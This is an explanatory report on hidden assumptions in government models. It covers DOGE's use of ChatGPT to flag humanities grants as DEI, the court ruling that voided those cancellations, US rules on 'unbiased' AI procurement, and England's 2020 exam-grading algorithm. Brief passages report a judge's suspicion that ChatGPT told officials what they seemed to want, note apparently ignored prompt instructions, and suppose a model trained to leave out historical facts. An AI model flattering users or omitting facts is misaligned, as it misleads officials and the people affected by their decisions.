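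Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants first. In an email of 7 February, *NEH EO Award Review Spreadsheet*, the agency's chief information officer, Bobley (2025), asked division directors to check every award made since 2021. Staff rated each grant low, medium or high for its connection to the subjects in the executive orders, or marked it "N/A", but did not cancel any.

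DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list headed "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

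Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had marked "N/A". He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation.

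The test had become broader at each step:

| Step | What put a grant at risk |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14151, January | Funding to "provide or advance" DEI |
| Bobley's email, February | A project that would "focus on or promote" listed subjects, "in whole or in part" |
| Fox's prompt, March | A description that might "relate at all to DEI" |

A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, plainly relates to race, but that does not mean the film would advance a diversity program. The wording of the January order would have required an official to consider the film's purpose, while Fox's wording made that unnecessary.

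### What an LLM does with an undefined term

Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it understood the term. An LLM writes one word or fragment at a time, choosing likely continuations of the text so far based on patterns in its training data, so it can answer without a definition. If the prompt does not define a term, the answer depends on the words and contexts that usually accompany it. For DEI these include company policies, grant applications, dictionary entries and political attacks, whose writers meant different things by the term.

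A human assistant might have asked whether Fox meant diversity programs or any subject involving a minority. An LLM can ask such questions too, but this prompt required ChatGPT to begin with "Yes." or "No." and explain its answer afterwards. The words "at all" meant that even the faintest connection to DEI was enough for a "Yes." The limit of 120 characters, or about 20 words, left little room to express doubt. The instruction to respond "factually" could not help, because whether something counts as DEI is a factual question only once DEI has been defined.

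One of the 1,162 descriptions was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about the plastics industry's campaign between 1950 and 1980 to persuade city officials to rewrite building and waste codes in its favour. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced officials, affecting waste management and infrastructure codes, and added the tag "#DEI". The explanation summarises the project fairly, but nothing in it concerns diversity, equity or inclusion.

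That answer is also about 170 characters long and contains the phrase "this description", which the full prompt told ChatGPT not to use. Either ChatGPT ignored two of its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. A log of what he submitted and when would show which happened.

Two grants for veterans' discussion groups show more clearly what DEI came to mean in practice. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a group for Chinese American veterans of wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan, because the project would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a group in which veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas would read war literature together, because the project focused on veterans. The main difference between the two descriptions was the ethnicity of the veterans.

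In other cases ChatGPT seems to have reacted to a single word. It answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibition. Applicants had good reason to use such words, since the law that created NEH directs it to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". An undefined "DEI" therefore covered much of what Congress had asked the agency to fund. Fortune (2026) reported that a museum's $350,000 grant for heating and air conditioning was also cancelled.

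McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. This is plausible, because LLMs tend to give users the answers they seem to want. But ChatGPT also answered "No" to some descriptions, and the ruling cites no test of this. Fox could have tested it by submitting the same descriptions with a definition of DEI, or by asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI, then counting how many verdicts changed.

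### From the spreadsheet to the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), another plaintiff, says he marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI. A cautious rating by an NEH specialist thus counted the same as a one-line answer from ChatGPT.

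The imposed assumption was that a grant which "relates at all to DEI" should lose its funding. Trump's order to stop paying for DEI was a policy choice, but whether a particular project promotes DEI is largely a question of fact once the term is defined, and the obvious place to check is the grant application. Fox and Cavanaugh used the short descriptions in the spreadsheet and did not read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

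DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40 grants awarded under President Biden. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled the other 420 or so without that label. On these figures, a grant without the label still had roughly a nine in ten chance of cancellation. The cancellations also rested on a second assumption, that any open grant from the Biden years was suspect. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

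McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he rejected several, including one that treated the digitisation of African-American newspapers as DEI.

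Fox sent the termination letters himself, from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The version that McMahon reproduced mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It says the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and cites a different executive order, on reducing the federal bureaucracy. A museum director who received it could not have known that a chatbot's interpretation of the word "inclusive" had played a part in the decision, and so could not have disputed that interpretation.

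### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon decided the case without a trial, on the ground that no material fact was in real dispute, and found three violations.

The first concerned whether DOGE had authority over the grants. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to award grants, with a duty to take advice from a council of experts, and allowed for penalties when a recipient fails to carry out a grant's purposes. It gave DOGE no power over the grants, and a president cannot create such a power by executive order. McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but McMahon gave more weight to an email in which McDonald told Fox that the decision was Fox's.

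On free speech, McMahon held that NEH grants pay for the grantees' own expression, not a government message, so officials could not cancel them because they disliked the views they associated with a project. Whether ChatGPT had classified a project correctly made no difference, because officials acted on what they believed the project expressed. McMahon also held that cancelling grants for their association with the Biden administration was a separate violation.

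The third finding was that DOGE had sorted grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Courts allow the government to classify by race only when the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. When asked why the Colfax documentary was DEI, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race." He also testified that he had done nothing to ensure that the way ChatGPT identified DEI would not discriminate by race.

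The government argued that any such classification was ChatGPT's work. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox had called those answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon held that when officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications become the government's own under the Constitution.

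Under the ruling, agencies cannot defend a decision by saying that the software made it. This matters for any tool whose operator cannot explain its answers. The ruling does not bar agencies from using LLMs to review grants, and a keyword list or a panel of clerks applying the same test would have failed for the same reasons.

McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected, and permanently barred it from cancelling the same grants on similar grounds. The order does not require immediate payment. A grantee who wants to enforce a grant agreement as a contract may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government.

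### The right to set new priorities

The government's best argument was that elections are supposed to change what the government pays for. It quoted Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote in 1983 that a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising programs. It also cited Supreme Court decisions holding that the government need not subsidise every kind of protected speech. In the terms used for the flood maps, a president who funds the papers of George Washington rather than histories of urban planning is making a policy choice.

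McMahon accepted much of this for future awards. But Rehnquist had added that an agency must stay within the bounds Congress set, and Congress had told NEH to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. In the subsidy cases, Congress itself had decided what not to fund. The government's claims to be rewarding merit and cutting waste were weaker still, since nobody at DOGE had compared any projects on merit.

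If a higher court disagrees with McMahon, the disagreement may well be over jurisdiction. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court let the government keep grants frozen while litigation continued, reasoning that some of the claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon distinguished those cases because the claims in this case rested on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's powers. That distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not clearly endorsed it.

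The American Historical Association's timeline of the case ends with the ruling, so it does not show whether the government has since appealed. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about DEI-based cuts to research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026). That case appears to be *Thakur v. Trump*, in which an appeals court had treated DEI as a viewpoint. McMahon relied on the appeals court's decision. A refusal to hear a case leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it.

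### How the prompts came to light

NEH never published the prompt, and the government did not volunteer it in court. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision, with no selection criteria, keyword list or sign of AI among them. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another NEH official under oath in January 2026. They filed the exhibits in March, eleven months after the letters went out.

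The new material changed the outcome on one of the three claims, that DOGE lacked authority. In July 2025, with only the thin record available, McMahon had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on this claim, but in May 2026 they won on it. Some evidence never surfaced because officials had used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon declined to impose penalties for this because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved an intent to destroy evidence.

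A prompt can impose a policy as a regulation does, but without the publicity. If NEH had proposed a rule cancelling every grant that "relates at all to DEI", it would normally have had to publish the text, and someone would have asked what DEI meant. Once the plaintiffs had the prompt, any reader could see the test that Fox had applied, which is rarely possible with a trained model's numerical settings. The prompt did not contain ChatGPT's working definition of DEI, which readers can only infer from the answers, and a later model might answer the same prompt differently. The administration has since issued rules on what the government's own AI systems may say, but a prompt like Fox's can impose a policy on any model.

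DOGE used an LLM in a similar way at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where a script reviewed contracts and marked those it judged fit to cancel as "munchable". The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published the prompts in June 2025. The prompts gave the model more guidance than Fox did, for example by protecting contracts for direct patient care. But the model also had to judge whether the department's own staff could easily do the work, without any information about those staff, and it received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the script, told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output.

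## US federal rules on what government AI may say

DOGE's Justin Fox left DEI undefined in the prompt for reviewing humanities grants, so the answers depended partly on how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. Every company that builds an LLM makes such training choices, and the officials who use the model rarely see them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits the LLMs that federal agencies may buy. Its premise is that developers had built political assumptions into their models, but critics suspect that the order imposes different ones. The same question arises over an instruction to delete certain subjects from the government's main guide to AI risk, and over a May 2025 order on the assumptions that federal scientists may use.

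### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives three examples of the problem it addresses. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

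The first example matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, explaining that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Someone who asked for a picture of a Viking could not see this tuning, which was an imposed assumption, although it came from a company rather than a government.

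The order requires agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

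This order includes a description of DEI, unlike the January 2025 order behind the grant cancellations. The description covers distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which are matters of accuracy and equal treatment. But it also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Under a literal reading, a model that accurately explained psychologists' findings on unconscious bias to a personnel officer would be incorporating the concept. This wording is nearly as broad as Fox's "relate at all". The description is in the order's statement of purpose, not its definitions, so its legal force is unclear.

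### What vendors must supply

The order gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on 11 December, three weeks late. The memo repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It applies to every LLM an agency buys, except in national security systems, where agencies are only encouraged to follow it. Models obtained under free open-source licences are also exempt, though agencies should check them before use.

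Agencies must ask each vendor for four things: a policy on acceptable use, the summary "cards" in which developers describe a model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for:

- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a developer gives the model before any user types
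- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results of tests for bias, and the methods used
- any changes made by a company that resells someone else's model.

The memo advises against demanding a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. This matters little, because a purchasing officer could not identify a political view from the weights. Agencies' frequent use of resellers is a more serious limit. The Office of Management and Budget concedes that what a reseller can provide depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

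Agencies must make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, the vendor must then pay for taking the system out of service. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for staff to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

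### The exception for judgements users can see

Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user's prompt asks for them or they are "otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The second principle is in one respect a disclosure rule. Suppose an agency buys an assistant whose system prompt instructs it to put the case for lower taxes first whenever someone asks about the budget. The developer has broken the rule if the prompt is hidden, but has complied if a link at the top of the screen displays it, even though the answers are identical. The order supports this reading because it directs the budget office to let vendors satisfy the principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

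The rule also restricts content. The disclosure exception does not cover truth-seeking, so a false statement is a breach even if the developer discloses it. The exception also applies only to the ban on encoding judgements, not to the preceding sentence, which requires models to be neutral. An agency could therefore object that the tax assistant is not neutral, even if its prompt is displayed. Still, the sensible reading is that developers must get facts right and disclose opinions, which fairly closely follows the distinction between claims of fact and policy choices.

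The disclosed documents go to the agency's purchasing staff, and the "end user" is the official using the system. A person whose application the official is considering sees neither the documents nor the prompt. The exception would also have covered Fox's prompt, since the user supplied the judgement in it. The ban covers only judgements that are encoded intentionally, so it does not cover a slant that a model picked up from its training data.

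### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave its contracting officers a standard contract clause on 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline. The clause is stricter than the memo in some ways and looser in others.

| | Order 14319 | Memo M-26-04 | Energy clause |
|---|---|---|---|
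| Names DEI as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Allows slant the user asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the request is explicit |
| Allows slant the user can readily see | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vendor pays to remove a failed system | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The department's covering letter repeats the "readily accessible" exception in its definitions, but the clause that binds the contractor omits it. Unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The tax assistant would therefore fail with or without the link. The word "intentionally" now applies only to partisan framing, so a contractor could breach the clause through an unintended slant.

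Contractors must test for bias, check every year that the system complies, and fix at their own expense any systematic bias the department identifies. If they do not, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in evaluations that affect future contracts. The clause also applies to subcontractors, but not to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department found the policy too complex to apply to research for now.

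### Whether neutrality can be measured

The budget office and the Energy Department suggest testing with prompt pairs. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them, and compares the answers for quality, length and hedging. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results from 1,350 such pairs in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic chose the topics and used one of its own models to grade the answers, though it released the test for others to run.

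Other methods give very different results. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Earlier that year, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the 30, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both results could be correct. OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's traffic, including recipes and computer code, and used an AI model to grade the replies. Westwood and colleagues used only political questions and let members of the public decide what counted as slanted.

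In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied how language models respond to a popular quiz of 62 political statements. Models gave substantially different answers when they could reply freely instead of picking from the quiz's options. Rewording a statement could also change the answer.

Prompt pairs also cause a problem when one side of a pair is factually wrong. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, 80 concern values, and the other 20 each include a request that relies on a false claim, such as that North Carolina's tide gauges show no rise in sea level. Model A writes both halves of every pair equally persuasively and scores 100%. Model B does the same for the 80 but corrects the false claims, and scores 80%. Model A therefore does better on the neutrality test, although Model B better follows the truth-seeking principle. The agency could drop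 the 20 pairs, but someone would have to decide which disputes are factual. Energy's clause makes the conflict worse by protecting "any" viewpoint.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that full neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and proposed eight ways to approximate it. The scores support aiming for an approximation. A gap as wide as 94% to 66% probably reflects a real difference between models, and an agency could reasonably ask a vendor to explain it. No score can certify a model as neutral, so if a contract requires neutrality without naming a test, whoever later chooses the test decides what the requirement means.

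### Deletions from the AI risk framework

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the day Trump signed the order. According to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the plan called for federal purchasing standards to favour AI that reflects "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

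That guide, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), contains less of this than the instruction implies. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in it, but it recommends that organisations assess the environmental impact of training and running AI models. It refers to DEI explicitly. One of its main headings recommends giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risks, and it lists DEI experts among the people who might help to design a system.

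NIST's July 2024 companion guide on generative AI has more on the other two subjects. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the guide warns of large-scale misinformation campaigns and cites an estimate that training one LLM can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. The plan's instruction names only the main framework, so it is unclear whether the companion guide must change.

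Deleting the DEI passages would remove one of the framework's safeguards against hidden assumptions. NIST says it wants diverse teams because they share ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, "making these implicit aspects more explicit". The framework cites no evidence for this, and its definition of a diverse team covers disciplines and expertise as well as demographics, so a revision could keep most of the advice without mentioning DEI. Careless editing could do more damage by also removing the advice to define who oversees an AI system, and how, which is under the DEI heading but unrelated to DEI. The duty to document a system's assumptions and limitations is under another heading and would survive.

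NIST's framework is voluntary, but under the Energy Department's letter, contractors' AI systems need to comply with the framework's guidance. For now, those contractors must follow both a framework that prioritizes DEI and a clause implementing an order that describes DEI as destructive. If NIST makes the deletions, the contractors' obligations will change without a contract amendment.

NIST (2026) listed the deletions among its tasks in a March presentation. In mid-2026, its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still described version 1.0 as under revision, and no new text appears to have come out since. NIST has promised to log each change with a version number, date and description. If it keeps that promise, readers will be able to compare the versions, which they can seldom do when someone removes an option from software. A revision may also need a new title. In September 2026 Trump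 ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though some still use the old term, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### The order on "Gold Standard Science"

Executive Order 14303, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, covers all scientific models, including those behind flood and rainfall estimates. It requires agencies, as far as the law and practicality allow, to publish the data, models and source code behind scientific information that has a substantial effect on important policies. Officials must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should mention a model's material assumptions when they report its results. For a flood map, that would mean stating that it assumes stationarity, which would address much of the problem with FEMA's maps.

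The order also lets officials use "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" to guide decisions only where the law requires them or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". Its main example is RCP 8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions that depends on implausibly heavy use of coal. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had already argued in *Nature* in 2020 that treating this scenario as the expected outcome was misleading. An agency that presented it as a forecast would be making a factual error.

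Unlikely scenarios can still be appropriate for testing a design. Engineers size the spillways of dangerous dams for floods far rarer than the 1% flood, because a failure could kill thousands of people. The order restricts "overly" precautionary assumptions, but how much precaution is too much is a value judgement left to whoever applies the order. The exception for scenarios that are "otherwise pertinent" could allow almost any scenario or almost none. The order also has no matching limit on overly optimistic assumptions. An analyst who assumes that sea-level rise will not speed up must disclose the assumption, but the clause on precaution does not restrict its use. Each agency head must put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations, so the person who decides whether a scientist was too cautious may well owe the job to the president.

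### Removing assumptions or imposing them

Supporters of the AI order can point out that it addresses a real problem. Developers steer their models with instructions that users cannot see, and before the memo few agencies had a standard way to ask about them. It is reasonable to require system prompts and bias tests as a condition of purchase, whichever party is in power.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published by a policy institute that focuses on Black communities, calls the order's implications for them "deeply concerning". An example from housing shows why someone might think so. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk and gave most Black neighbourhoods the lowest grade. A model that follows the truth-seeking principle has to report this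 when a housing official asks about it. But a vendor worried about the ban on incorporating "systemic racism" might train the model to leave it out. The vendor has an incentive to be overcautious because it bears the cost if the agency finds a breach. An official who reads the incomplete answer has no sign that anything is missing.

The memo is less open to this objection than the order because it does not name DEI or list forbidden concepts. Its effect therefore depends largely on which outputs agencies treat as violations. Outsiders have little say in that because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A citizen who thinks a government chatbot favours the administration cannot sue under the order.

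China's rules go much further than the American ones, which bind only what the government buys. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". The AI Action Plan also directed NIST to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. M-26-04 lets agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to a model to comply with the regulations of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", but it has no equivalent question about changes made to satisfy the US government.

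## England's 2020 exam grades and the documentation of assumptions

The vendor documents that American agencies collect under M-26-04 do not reach the people whose cases an AI system helps decide. In England in 2020, by contrast, anyone could read the instruction behind the exam grading model four months before the model was used, and the full formula on the day the grades came out. The case shows how much such openness can do about an imposed assumption.

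### The minister's direction

Pupils in England take A levels at 18, and universities admit them largely on their grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had advised holding them with social distancing, but now had to produce grades without them.

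In *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, dated 31 March, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual to start from schools' own judgements, standardise them across schools, and ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". The Department for Education published the letter on 3 April on the web page *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual* (2020).

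The instruction combined a policy choice with a factual claim. Keeping a 2020 grade worth about as much as a 2019 grade is a policy choice, because pupils from different years compete for the same university places and jobs. The factual claim was that the pupils of 2020, taken together, would have done about as well as those before them. That was plausible nationally, since the share of A-level grades at A or above had moved by only about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. It was much less plausible for a single school, but Ofqual itself chose to hold each school to its past results, which Williamson had not asked it to do.

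Ofqual was legally required only to "have regard to" the direction. In a written statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) said that it could have rejected the direction but had decided that following it was best for students. The direction still affected the design. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), considered whether to grade generously, since a wrongly low grade harms a pupil more than a wrongly high one. It listed the direction first among the reasons for limiting any generosity.

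### How a school's past capped its pupils

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and for a ranking of the pupils. Earlier research suggested that teachers rank their pupils well but grade them generously, with about a third of estimates too high, half right and a sixth too low. For most classes, the model therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It calculated a distribution of grades for the school and assigned them to pupils in order of rank.

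For each grade, the calculation was

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*),

where *P* is the share of this year's pupils who receive that grade or better and *c* is the share who did so at the same school in earlier years. The other terms adjust for the ability of the group. From national patterns and pupils' results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, Ofqual predicted the share that would reach the grade among the school's earlier pupils (*p*) and among this year's (*q*). The factor *r* reduced the adjustment where Ofqual could not trace everyone's GCSE results.

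In an invented school, 60 pupils took history A level over the previous three years and 20 are taking it in 2020. The two groups have similar GCSE results, so *q* equals *p* and the past grade distribution carries over unchanged.

| Grade or better | Past pupils (of 60) | Share | Pupils in 2020 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 15 | 25% | 5 |
| C | 39 | 65% | 13 |
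| D | 54 | 90% | 18 |
| E | 60 | 100% | 20 |

Suppose Amina is the best history pupil her school has had for years. Her teachers submit an A* and rank her first, but the model gives her an A because nobody at the school got an A* in the previous three years. If her teachers expected an A for the pupil ranked second, that pupil gets a B.

Amina's GCSE results hardly help her. In the example subject that Ofqual used to explain its method, 36% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE went on to get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. Suppose Amina is in the top tenth and replaces a pupil from the fifth tenth in a class of 20 that otherwise matches earlier years. The predicted share of A* grades then rises by about 1.8 points. The model awards an A* in a class of that size only when the share reaches 2.5%, which is half a pupil, so Amina still gets an A. The last step moved the grade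 boundaries nationally to match the predicted totals for the subject. This could lift a pupil who had just missed a grade, but it took no account of anyone's work.

The same arithmetic applied at the bottom of the class. In Ofqual's worked example, four of a school's 89 earlier pupils had failed, so the model provisionally gave a U to the lowest-ranked of its 35 pupils in 2020, whatever grade the teachers had submitted.

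Ofqual decided against allowing for schools whose results were improving. Only 0.8% of schools and colleges had seen their GCSE results rise by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016, so past improvement was a poor guide to the next year's results. In Ofqual's consultation, 45% of respondents agreed with this approach and 29% had no view. The reasoning is sound for schools in general, but the decision gave pupils at the few schools that really were improving grades based on the results of weaker predecessors.

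### The exemption for small classes

A statistical model cannot reliably predict the grades of three pupils from the results of nine others, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of entries this year, *n*, and the number of past entries, *h*, which is 2 ÷ (1/*n* + 1/*h*). Ofqual used the teachers' grades when this was below 5, only the model when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between.

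| Pupils in 2020 | Past pupils | Size | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 60% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

If Amina had attended a school where three pupils took history, she would have received her A*.

Because teachers tended to be generous, the exemption raised grades wherever classes were small. German has many small classes, and its share of grades at A or above was 15.8 percentage points higher than the national statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. Private schools often have small classes, and their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual told MPs that it had known about this effect but had found no solution, and that private schools would have had a bigger advantage if everyone had received their teachers' grades.

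### Results day and the reversal

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, or about 281,000, from what teachers submitted. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. The model raised 2.2% of grades.

A grade lowered by the model was not necessarily wrong. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Teachers' grades would have put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 27.6% under the model and 25.2% in 2019. Teachers' generosity also varied between schools, so using their grades unadjusted would have penalised pupils whose teachers were strict.

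The model was not very accurate for individuals. *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, by the chair of the Commons Education Committee (Halfon, 2020), put its average accuracy across subjects at around 60%. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, more than 90% of pupils were within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. These tests assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exam marking is also imprecise, and that the chance of a pupil getting the grade a senior examiner would give is broadly similar. But unlike a pupil who sits an exam, Amina could not influence the mark.

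The government began to retreat a couple of days before the results came out, when it decided to let mock exams count. In a second direction, issued on results day, Williamson (2020) expressed confidence in Ofqual's approach but required a new appeal route that let pupils claim a higher grade from a valid mock exam. On 17 August, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that every pupil, including GCSE pupils whose results were due that week, would get the higher of the school's grade and the model's. As a result, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, against about 25% a year earlier. The change removed the cap on Amina's grade, but it introduced another doubtful assumption, that teachers at all schools had been equally generous.

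### What publication achieved

The day after results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote to the statistics regulator and listed the model's assumptions: that the national grade distribution had to stay within a point or two of earlier years, that the rankings contained no error, and that most schools' results were relatively fixed. The Society could criticise the model so precisely and quickly because Ofqual had published its full method on results day.

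Less precise criticism had started earlier. On 21 July Ofqual released an outline of the model, which the Society called "a general, verbal description". That month Schools Week reported a study by the company SchoolDash, which found that thousands of pupils at rapidly improving schools could lose out. Sir Jon Coles, a former senior official at the education department, warned ministers that the approach risked getting hundreds of thousands of results wrong. His warning looks reasonable given the committee's later figure of 60% accuracy, which implies roughly 290,000 wrong grades at A level alone.

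In July, the Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately. In its reply of 6 August, Ofqual (2020) agreed that transparency mattered but refused to publish the complete method before results day, because pupils might work out their grades early or wrongly believe that they had. The statistics regulator supported this decision. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts to help with the model, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that, as the Society read it, would have stopped them commenting on the final choice for some years.

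Publication therefore made the assumption easy to attack but did not stop Ofqual from using it. The attacks succeeded only when critics could name pupils who had lost university places. Ofqual had expected some of these cases. It estimated that the problem of bright pupils in historically low-attaining schools affected about 0.2% of grades, and it planned to correct these on appeal because it could not identify them beforehand. The committee was struck most by Ofqual's failure to run a proper trial once it had the teachers' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) similarly found that the regulators in all four UK nations had mostly checked results in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades.

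### What current documentation rules ask for

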